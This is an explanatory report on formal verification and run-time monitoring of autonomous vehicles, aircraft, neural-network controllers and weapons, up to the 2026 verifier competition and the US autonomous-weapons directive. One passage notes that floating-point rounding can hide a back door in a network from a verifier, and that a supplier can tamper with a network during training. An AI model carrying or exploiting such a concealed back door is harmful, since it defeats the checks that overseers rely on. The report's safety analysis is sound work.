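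Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer removed the straight-line assumption in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021). They treated an encounter as a game in which the other pilot may make the worst possible moves, and proved that the first pilot always has a response that prevents a near-collision. This comes closer to the problem of defending against an enemy than the earlier proofs did. But the theorem assumes a limit on how sharply the other aircraft can climb or descend, and it fails if that aircraft is the more agile of the two. Such a limit is reasonable for airliners, but a missile defence would have to assume that its enemy's missiles were limited too.

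### Checking the vehicle while it moves

Jeannin's group also suggested checking each advisory in flight and replacing any that fell outside the safe region. This is an instance of the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. A complicated, unverified controller runs the vehicle, a simple, verified controller stands by, and a decision module switches to the simple one when the vehicle nears the boundary of the safe region. The arrangement is attractive for controllers that learn from data because complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet feasible, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026).

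In the braking example, a learned controller could drive the car in any way, except that the decision module would allow acceleration only if d is at least S and would otherwise apply the brakes. The module's test must trigger braking early enough. If it triggers only when d reaches zero, the car is already crashing, and if it triggers only when d is less than v²/2b, the car can no longer stop in time.

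Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, showed how to derive the tests from the safety proof itself. The proof establishes that every run of the model is safe, so the remaining question during a journey is whether the real vehicle is behaving like some run of the model. KeYmaera X turns that question into a formula of plain arithmetic on sensor readings, together with a proof that the formula is right. On the wet road, the three kinds of ModelPlex monitor would do the following:

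| Monitor | Test | Result on the wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Did the controller choose an option that the model allows? | Always passes, and the car crashes |
| Model monitor | Did distance and speed change as the equations predict? | Fails after half a second of braking, at 19 m/s instead of 18.5, when it is too late to stop |
| Prediction monitor, allowing for braking as weak as 4 m/s² | Could the car lose the ability to stop before the next test? | Fails before the car accelerates, and braking at once leaves 4.35 metres to spare |

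Only the prediction monitor protects the car, because its designers anticipated a wet road. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no monitor can guarantee safety if the real vehicle can depart from the model without limit. But monitors let a vehicle check, many times a minute, an assumption that engineers would otherwise make once, during design. If the model monitor's check fails often, the engineers also learn that their equations need work.

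A monitor is a program, so a mistake in translating it into machine code could invalidate the proven guarantee. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, connected three provers to extend the guarantee to the machine code, and tried the result on ordinary robot hardware. The main remaining assumption was the model of the physical world, which the monitors check. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applied a KeYmaera X proof and run-time monitoring to the controller of Autoware, an open-source program for driving cars.

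All these monitors depend on the measured value of d. If the vision software fails to detect a stationary lorry, d becomes the distance to whatever is beyond it, and the monitor lets the car accelerate into the lorry. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses this by applying the Simplex idea to perception, with learned software and a safety component working together.

### Run-time assurance on an F-16

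Aviation engineers call this kind of supervision run-time assurance. American F-16s have carried a form of it since 2014. Their ground-collision avoidance system predicts the aircraft's path, and if that path meets the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, and flying into the ground has been the leading cause of death in F-16s.

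Switching abruptly to a fallback is disruptive, however, and Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly calculates what would happen if the aircraft began its fallback manoeuvre now, a 180-degree turn at constant height. The smallest margin from any limit during that imagined turn is h. The system then mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's:

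```
command = (1 - λ) × pilot + λ × fallback
λ = e^(-βh)     if h is positive, otherwise 1
```

The designers choose β. If β is 1, the fallback has 5 per cent of the control at a margin of 3, 37 per cent at a margin of 1, and all of it at zero, where the aircraft does what the calculation has shown to be safe. The accompanying theorem states that an aircraft whose motion follows the equations and that starts with a positive margin never crosses a limit, whatever the pilot commands.

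In September 2024 the team completed 14 test points in five flights from Edwards Air Force Base. A pilot deliberately tried to break through a floor at 18,700 feet, a ceiling at 22,700 feet and the edge of a permitted area, in one case for ten minutes, and did not succeed. But the force on the aircraft exceeded its 4 g limit several times by a fraction of a g. The designers had enforced that limit only by capping the command, which would have been enough if the aircraft had responded as their equations predicted. The real controls overshot. The team reported complete success, and an overshoot this small was harmless, but as in the wet road example, the vehicle broke a proved limit because the model was too simple. The equations also left out wind and changes in airspeed.

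A human flew all of these tests. Learned controllers have flown the same aircraft, including in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023, with safety pilots on board. The Guardrails theorem assumes very little about the source of the commands, so it should apply to learned controllers too. The flight tests are weaker evidence for these controllers, because a program can issue rapid combinations of commands that no pilot would try, and so might expose more of the differences between the equations and the aircraft. Singletary and colleagues cite an earlier trial of run-time assurance with a neural network in control, but the aircraft was only taxiing. According to *GURU* (2026), American and European bodies are still developing a joint standard for learned components in aviation.

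### When the fallback is dangerous

Every proof of this kind assumes that the fallback leads to safety. Stopping is safe for a train on line 14, but a car that stops on a level crossing or in the fast lane faces a new danger. Passive safety permits stopping in either place. Mitsch and his co-authors remark that a passively safe robot can still "go kamikaze" by stopping where others cannot avoid it.

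They therefore also proved a stronger property, passive friendly safety, which requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop. If a van approaches at 20 m/s and its driver takes a second to react before braking at 5 m/s², the robot must come to rest at least 60 metres in front of it. A car that brakes suddenly for a child may not be able to leave the van behind it 60 metres, in which case no action is safe for everyone.

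On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked hard, struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision, which triggered a fallback to pull over out of traffic, and the taxi dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, and a proof that the car pulls over after every side collision could have been valid. But the classification that triggered the fallback was wrong, and the taxi should have stayed still.

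The Guardrails turn has a similar weakness. It keeps the aircraft within its permitted area and heights, but the calculation doesn't include other aircraft, so the turn could lead to a collision. The team lists accounting for other aircraft as future work. Adding a constraint makes the fallback safer in one respect, but the fallback then works in fewer situations.

That number matters because the decision module can let the main controller act freely only where the fallback is certain to succeed, so a conservative fallback restricts how the vehicle can drive. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) gave a mobile robot several verified fallbacks and a safe way to switch among them, which widened the area in which a learned controller could drive. The robot remained safe when they deliberately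 introduced faults. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses a different problem: a series of individually safe manoeuvres can leave a vehicle without enough resources to finish its journey. This is an inconvenience for a delivery van, but an aircraft that keeps turning away from its only runway will eventually run out of fuel.

### A formal rule of blame

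No car can be guaranteed to avoid every accident, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it. Engineers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, therefore proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) that a driverless car should be guaranteed never to cause an accident. They called the idea Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It expresses five rules of good driving mathematically. In brief, a driver should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on the right of way, and should take care where the view is poor and avoid any accident that can be avoided without causing another.

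For following another car, the rule is close to the braking example. The rear car must be able to stop even if it accelerates for its whole response time, but it may count on the distance the front car needs to stop:

```
safe distance = S - (front car's speed)² / (2 × its hardest braking)
```

If both cars travel at 20 m/s and the front car can brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance is 54.35 − 25, or 29.35 metres. When the distance becomes too short, the rear car must make the RSS "proper response", which here means braking at no less than 5 m/s². *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) points out that this fits the Simplex architecture well, with any driving program as the main controller and the proper response as the fallback. It treats each vehicle as a black box, so nobody has to model the driving program.

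RSS also includes a theorem that there would be no accidents if every driver obeyed its rules. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that such proofs need constraints on everyone in traffic, including human drivers, who have not agreed to them. Mobileye answers that the rules formalise the duty of care the law already imposes on drivers. That is a fair defence of RSS as a standard of conduct, but the theorem does not predict how many accidents there will be. For example, a car that brakes sharply at shadows may be hit from behind repeatedly without breaking the rule on following distance.

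*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected that Mobileye had written the rules as equations of motion rather than in a formal logic, so nobody could derive their consequences or find conflicts between them. Researchers have supplied much of what was missing. *Algorithmic Ethics* restated the rules in a logic of obligation and permission, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) set out logical foundations for the proofs and discussed RSS's progress towards its goal and what it still needed. Each traffic situation still needs its own condition, response and proof. The 2024 work uses Event-B, a descendant of the method behind line 14, to organise the many variations.

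Another complaint is that the distances are too long. *ScenePilot* (2026) calls the formulas intentionally conservative, which it considers desirable for cars on the road but a hindrance to researchers looking for difficult test cases. The distances depend on choices that mathematics cannot settle. If the rear car assumes a wet road for itself and a dry one for the car in front, the safe distance rises from 29 metres to 40, and in heavy traffic other drivers will move into the gap. A slower response also lengthens the distance. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) considers cars that leave part of their driving to a remote computer. Each extra fifth of a second of network delay would add about six metres.

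The rules work as well as they do because most people on the road want to avoid a collision. A hostile driver could exploit them by repeatedly cutting in front of the car. This would force one proper response after another and could bring the car to a halt on the motorway without any contact, even though the hostile driver would be to blame under RSS.

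## Proofs about neural networks that steer or advise

With a runtime monitor, engineers can use a learned controller without understanding it, as long as they have a safe fallback and reliable measurements. If a neural network supplies the measurements, or gives advice that a crew will follow, the engineers need evidence about the network itself.

A neural network is a long calculation made up of neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by constants, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A training program, rather than a person, sets the constants by adjusting them repeatedly until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples.

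Hoare's rules do apply to this calculation, which is a sequence of assignments and usually has no loops. But his method also requires someone to state what is true partway through. A railway engineer can state that no track section from 1 to n is occupied, having written the loop to make that true. Nobody knows a comparable statement about a neuron deep inside a trained network. Only the inputs and outputs have a known meaning, so the properties people try to prove nearly always have this form:

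```
for every input x in region X, the output f(x) is in region Y
```

X might contain every position and speed of an aircraft approaching from the left, and Y every output that advises a right turn. In practice, a verifier searches for an input in X whose output falls outside Y (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). If it can show that no such input exists, it has proved the property, and if it finds one, the engineers have a concrete counterexample.

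### Bounds and branches

Consider a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

```
y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x)
```

The property to prove is that y is at most 1.5. It is true because y is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, carries a range of values through each step. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so the method gives 2 as an upper bound on y. This bound is correct but too weak, because the method treats the two ranges as independent, although the two neurons can never both be positive.

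Branch and bound recovers that fact by splitting the problem. If x is at least 0, the second neuron gives 0 and the first gives at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The two branches cover every input, which completes the proof.

Better bounds reduce the need for branching. CROWN, the method behind the strongest current verifier, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and shows that y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1, without branching. Bounds from lines can still be too loose. For z = |x| − |x − ½|, which takes four ReLUs, the best such bound is 1, but the true maximum is ½. Splitting at x = 0 lowers the bound to ½.

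The losses build up from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the calculation between two graphics processors to save memory, which forced them to use intervals for some neurons in deeper networks. Their bounds matched CROWN's almost exactly with two layers of 256 neurons, but with six layers they were looser by about 750 or more, which would make them useless for most purposes.

Branching can also be slow, because n neurons that could each be positive or negative may produce 2ⁿ branches, which is about a million for 20 neurons and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that the verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. They showed how to turn any logical puzzle of a standard kind into a question about a network, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every such puzzle quickly. Most computer scientists believe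 that no method can do this. Real networks are usually much easier to verify than the worst case, because good bounds eliminate most branches early. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks usually use sound but incomplete methods, which never report a false property as proved but may give no answer.

### Reluplex and ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, advises turns. In an early prototype, 45 small neural networks replaced a large lookup table. Each network had five inputs, such as the speed and course of the intruding aircraft, and 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. It scored each of five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, and the system chose the one with the lowest score. Before 2017, verifiers built for neural networks could handle only 10 to 20 neurons.

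Katz and colleagues based their program, Reluplex, on the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function, and corrects the violations one at a time. It branches on a neuron only after five corrections. Branching on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

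They tested ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (first of two such cases) | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
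| If the intruder is near and coming from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network repeats it or gives "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row revealed a real fault. It confirmed a disagreement between the network and the lookup table that the developers had already seen in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network. Another property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is far away, failed for 35 networks. The developers judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault lay in the specification, as it did with the interlock's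 Cancel operation.

The size of the region X greatly affected how long a proof took. Reluplex needed six seconds to prove that one network's advice stayed the same when the inputs moved slightly from a chosen point. When Katz and colleagues allowed the inputs to move ten times as far, the proof took four hours.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers now compare their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, proving 139 properties and refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. One of the three, the French tool PyRAT, proved the first property in the table above in under three seconds for each of the 45 networks, whereas Reluplex had needed almost three hours on average. Part of the gain comes from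 graphics processors, which can evaluate thousands of branches at once.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN's lines with branch and bound. Of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition, it settled 3,164. Its results on some of the networks most relevant to vehicles and vision were as follows:

| Network | Questions | Proved | Refuted | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
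| Aircraft taxiing by camera, with generated images | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16, a photograph classifier | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

VGGNet-16 was the largest network, with 138 million parameters, but size is a poor guide to difficulty. None of the traffic sign networks had more than 1.8 million parameters, and no tool proved any property of them. Difficulty depends as much on the property being checked as on the network, and some of the properties for VGGNet-16 let only one pixel change. The vision transformers had at most 76,000 parameters, but their calculations are harder to bound with straight lines. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies similar bounds to attention layers, the characteristic component of transformers, in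 GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters, far fewer than current language models have.

Vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months by directing Anthropic's Claude Code. It settled 3,108 questions in the main part, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it, while the winner gave one.

Other tools did worse. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect, and the established tool nnenum gave 58. Agate, a newcomer, gave 955, partly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. These figures matter because most of these verifiers are large, fast programs that nobody has proved correct.

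The scoring can also miss errors, because it penalises a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, while the winner reported 123, and no other tool refuted any of ACT's. ACT may have found a better method, but it gave ten wrong answers on other networks. The lack of refutations shows little about whether its proofs are sound, since the people who set these questions had removed most of those with easy counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate checker can confirm, which would apply the old division between prover and checker to neural networks.

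### Proofs over numbers that computers do not use

Many verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers round. Suppose part of a network calculates

```
y = ReLU((x + 100,000,000) - 100,000,000)
```

for x between 0.5 and 1. Over the real numbers y equals x, so a verifier can prove that y is at least 0.5. Networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, where neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. The computer rounds the sum back to 100 million, and y is always 0. The proof is valid, but it is about a different calculation.

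Training rarely produces constants like these, although a malicious supplier could choose them. In 2021 Dániel Zombori and colleagues showed how rounding can hide a back door in a network from a verifier that is supposed to find every counterexample. In ordinary networks, rounding matters mainly when an output lies very close to a limit. In those cases the result can depend on the order in which a processor adds the numbers, so a proof might not hold when the network runs on a different chip.

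The competition had to change its rules because of this. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that fell slightly outside X, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted a slightly looser version of it, and both counted as correct. In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to lie strictly within X and ran each one through one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes results for borderline cases repeatable but does not ensure that they hold on every machine.

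The remedy is to include rounding in the proof, as Astrée does for conventional flight software. PyRAT can do this when it runs on an ordinary processor. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses guarantees for the rounded arithmetic, and *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the larger errors from storing a network's constants with fewer digits to fit a small computer.

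### The network and the vehicle together

Each ACAS Xu property describes a single advisory, and none requires that aircraft stay apart. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and on how both aircraft move. Closed-loop verification analyses the network and the vehicle as one system over time.

Suppose a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Let p be the aircraft's distance in metres from the centre line, negative to the left and positive to the right. Once a second, the network moves the aircraft halfway back to the line, so p becomes p/2. If the aircraft starts within one metre of the line, it will be within a millimetre after ten seconds.

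A verifier that treats the network and the aircraft separately gets a very different answer. It adds a correction between −0.5 and 0.5 to a p between −1 and 1, which gives a new p between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten rounds the range has grown to about 58 metres on each side, because the analysis omits the fact that the network steers right when the aircraft is on the left. Tools for closed loops must therefore preserve the connection between the position and the correction. Many use zonotopes, which are shapes that record how several quantities depend on the same unknowns. Zonotopes can pass through the linear part of a layer without loss of precision.

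Following the vehicle step by step covers only a limited time, whereas an invariant holds for all time. If every p from −1 to 1 leads to a new p in the same range, then by induction an aircraft that starts in that range never strays more than a metre. An ordinary network verifier can check this condition in a single query over all inputs in the region, if someone writes the vehicle's motion as part of the network.

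Two sets of questions in the 2026 competition have this form. One concerns 12 networks that combine a controller, a model of the vehicle and a learned formula for the safe region. Three tools settled all 12, proving half and refuting half. The other concerns a small flying robot and uses a quantity that must keep falling until the robot is steady, much as Turing asked programmers for a quantity that falls until the program stops. Two tools settled all 80 questions, proving 68. But the largest of the 12 networks had about 4,000 constants, and the vehicle models had at most six variables. The robot's motion was modelled by a small network trained to imitate the usual equations, so the proofs about the robot apply to an approximation of a model.

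In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the prototype ACAS Xu networks in a closed loop with the movement of the aircraft, and the results were worse than the individual pieces of advice had suggested. Even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight, they found encounters in which the networks' advice led to a collision, although all the properties that Katz and colleagues had proved still held.

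### No formula for a pedestrian

The inputs of ACAS Xu are speeds, angles and distances, so an engineer can describe a region of them in a few lines. The input of a vision network is thousands of pixel brightnesses. To specify that the network must recognise pedestrians, someone would have to define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Engineers train a network for this job because nobody can write that definition.

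The usual substitute is local robustness. The verifier takes an image that a person has labelled, lets every pixel vary slightly, and proves that the network's classification stays the same. This rules out some attacks that alter an image imperceptibly, but the range of variation is so small that a proof for a photograph of one pedestrian does not cover a photograph of another. For the vision transformers in the competition, each pixel could change by only one brightness step in 255. Another set of 100 properties concerned small movements of an indoor robot's camera, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of them and refuted six.

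Training for robustness also reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network, built to tolerate pixel changes of up to two steps in 255, classified 84 per cent of the test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66 per cent. For a network of the same design built to tolerate changes of up to eight steps, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent. An error rate of about two in five would be unsafe in a car that reads road signs, even if all its answers were provably stable.

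A second approach replaces the camera with a generative network, which produces images from a few numbers. In the taxiing questions, the generator received the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, and a controller network used the resulting image to steer. The verifier could treat the two networks as one with only four inputs. Nine tools settled all 60 questions. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce, and nobody can list everything that leaves out. It does not cover a wet taxiway at sunset, for example, if the generator never learned to produce one.

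The third approach assumes a limit on the perception error and proves, without proving anything about the images, that the vehicle is safe whenever the error stays within that limit. Sayan Mitra and others at the University of Illinois call such an assumption a perception contract. In the taxiing example, suppose the vision network's estimate of p is wrong by e. The correction is then half of p + e, and the new p is p/2 − e/2. If e is never more than one metre either way, an aircraft that starts within a metre of the line stays within a metre. The proof therefore yields a precise requirement for the vision network, something no one can derive from the word "pedestrian".

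Engineers must still show that the network meets the requirement, usually with statistical evidence. They measure the network's error on n images for which they know the true position. If the next image comes from the same conditions, each of the n + 1 images is equally likely to have the largest error, so the chance that the new error exceeds all the earlier ones is at most 1 in n + 1. This is the simplest case of conformal prediction. Two tools in the competition, NNV and n2v, use conformal prediction to handle larger networks, but the resulting guarantees are only probabilistic.

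With 999 measured images, the chance is one in 1,000. At one image a second, the aircraft would exceed the limit about once every 17 minutes. Reducing this to once in a billion hours would require 3.6 trillion measured images. A single large error may do no harm if the aircraft is near the centre line, so the requirement could be somewhat looser. But errors tend to come in groups, since fog spoils one image after another. The assumption that conditions stay the same would also no longer hold if an enemy painted a false line on the taxiway.

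A contract works best for quantities such as distance and angle. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian, as with the undetected lorry earlier, the error has no useful upper limit. Engineers would then need a contract about how long the network can take to detect a person, which again requires images that represent everyone the car might meet.

### Guidance for learned components in aircraft

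DO-178C is a poor fit for learned components, so a joint committee of the American engineering society SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, began work on the problem in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, the committee's first publication, examines why existing standards are inadequate for machine learning.

The committee's main product is a process standard, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE opened a draft to public comment in August 2025. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from the same month, the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. Some supporting documents will come later, including a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. EUROCAE's target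 for that study is June 2027.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has moved faster with its own guidance. According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, the 283-page second issue of its concept paper on machine learning appeared in March 2024. The concept paper covers Level 1 AI, which assists people, and Level 2 AI, which works in a team with them. On 10 November 2025, EASA published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA presents them as its response to the European Union's AI Act.

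The proposal covers the same two levels. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it applies to systems that learn from data, with reinforcement learning and generative AI left for EASA to address later. A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. A network that advises a pilot therefore has at least a draft route to approval. The proposal excludes a network that learned by trial and error to fly an aircraft alone, because it covers neither that training method nor that level of autonomy.

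Formal verification may have a place in this process. EASA and Collins Aerospace published a joint study in 2023 on using it to support the approval of learned components, and Collins gave the competition three networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Its engineers could write meaningful specifications for these networks, for example that the estimate must move in the right direction when the sensor readings change. Seven tools settled whether all 62 properties held, and 17 were false.

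## What autonomous weapons and missile defence must show today

An aircraft maker that wants to use a neural network can at least read a draft of the evidence European regulators will expect. For American weapons, the main rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes systems that an operator can watch and override.

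A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A group must be discrete, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, and not a general class, such as one model of tank. Because the definition depends on who selects the target, a very simple program can be autonomous, while a neural network that steers a missile to a target an operator chose is not. The Patriot battery that shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003 was operating autonomously by this definition, because it fired in automatic mode without an order.

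### Verification without proof

The directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to go through "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" and realistic tests. In defence engineering, verification means checking by any suitable method that a system meets its requirements, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. A formal proof would be one acceptable kind of verification, but the directive does not mention it, and a weapon can pass without one.

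The directive requires evidence that gives "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, but does not quantify that confidence. It leaves it to one of the Pentagon's under secretaries to set minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

One passage comes close to describing model checking. When developers change the software of a weapon already in service, testers must identify any new operating states, and they may have to test the whole weapon again if the change affects how it moves between states. A model checker could find the new states instantly for the firing interlock in the first section. After the maintenance engineer's change to Arm, the interlock can reach six states instead of four, and in the two new ones the weapon has been armed or fired without authority. Testers would find these states only if they happened to try the right commands. Real weapons have far more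 states, but their modes and interlocks are often small enough to check this way.

Another requirement, that weapons can be reprogrammed quickly, makes proof harder to use. Before a weapon enters service, its developers must have demonstrated that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and testers must confirm that its AI can be rapidly reprogrammed with new data. The requirement is sensible, since Parnas thought that military software became reliable only through repairs in the field. But a proof about a neural network covers only the parameters the network had at the time. Retraining changes them, so the proof no longer applies, although a proof about a runtime monitor still does.

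### The activation properties in the directive

The directive's main purpose is to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This resembles the safety property that no weapon fires without an attack and proper authority, but the directive only requires developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". A proved interlock rules out all unauthorised shots, as long as its assumptions hold.

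The acceptable rate of unintended engagements should depend on how often the weapons fire. If one engagement in 10,000 is unintended, a force that carries out 100 engagements a year will make such a mistake about once a century. A force of cheap drones that carries out 100,000 a year will make about ten a year.

The directive's safety requirement also depends on what people intended, which no program variable records. The crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 authorised the shot but intended to hit a missile, so an interlock that checked only for authorisation would have let them fire.

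The response property appears in the definition of failure, under which developers may not minimise risk by building a weapon that never engages. This rules out the interlock that ignores every command, but it sets no deadline for a response. The directive's only time limit is on how long an engagement may last. A weapon must complete the engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else break it off or get further instructions from an operator. This requirement is another safety property, because a weapon that always breaks off at once would meet it.

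It is a good candidate for proof. Suppose a commander allows a drone to attack vehicles for 30 minutes in a square 10 kilometres wide. The software might contain this operation:

```
Fire:   if armed
           and clock < 30 minutes
           and measured target position is at least
               50 metres inside the square
        then fired := true
```

If the measured position is never wrong by more than 50 metres, and the drone fires only when that position is at least 50 metres inside the square, it is easy to prove that the drone never fires at a vehicle outside the square. This margin excludes about 2 per cent of the commander's area. But an enemy who broadcasts false navigation signals might shift the measured position by two kilometres, and the drone could then attack vehicles up to 1,950 metres outside the square.

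The directive handles this assumption better than many proofs do, because it makes the developer responsible for justifying it. It lists jamming, false signals and decoys among the possible causes of failure, and requires evidence that the weapon works against adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. That evidence has to come from tests and exercises. A proof could add assurance about the software, and testers could then concentrate on the sensors.

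### Senior review and its exceptions

Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the review before development, and the under secretary for acquisition for the one before entry into service. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since enacted a section on notification of such waivers, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

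Four kinds of weapon do not need the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend occupied bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, by engaging objects such as missiles
- similar weapons that defend unmanned vehicles
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers

These weapons must still meet the verification and testing requirements. A Patriot battery defending a base falls under the second exception, even in automatic mode. Senior officials therefore do not have to review some of the weapons that leave people the least time to correct a mistake.

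The public knows almost nothing about how the reviews work in practice. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) quotes a 2019 congressional report that found no weapon was known to have gone through one. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office that handles the requests, declined to comment on particular weapons. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department was still disclosing little three years later. There is therefore no public evidence that formal verification has played a part in any review, though it may have done so in secret.

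### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December.

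A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, concerned that a rapid update might shorten testing and verification or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). In the same month, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) proposed putting requirements for the review and verification of autonomous weapons into law.

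The Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for unmanned systems is due to have its first operational capability by 1 October 2027. The command's mission includes building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. This expansion makes the lack of a definition for "acceptable levels" more important.

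The June memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or materially change an AI system without federal approval. This requirement resembles the integrity property of seL4, and a verified kernel could help enforce it once a weapon is in service. But a supplier can also influence a neural network while training it, and a kernel cannot detect that.

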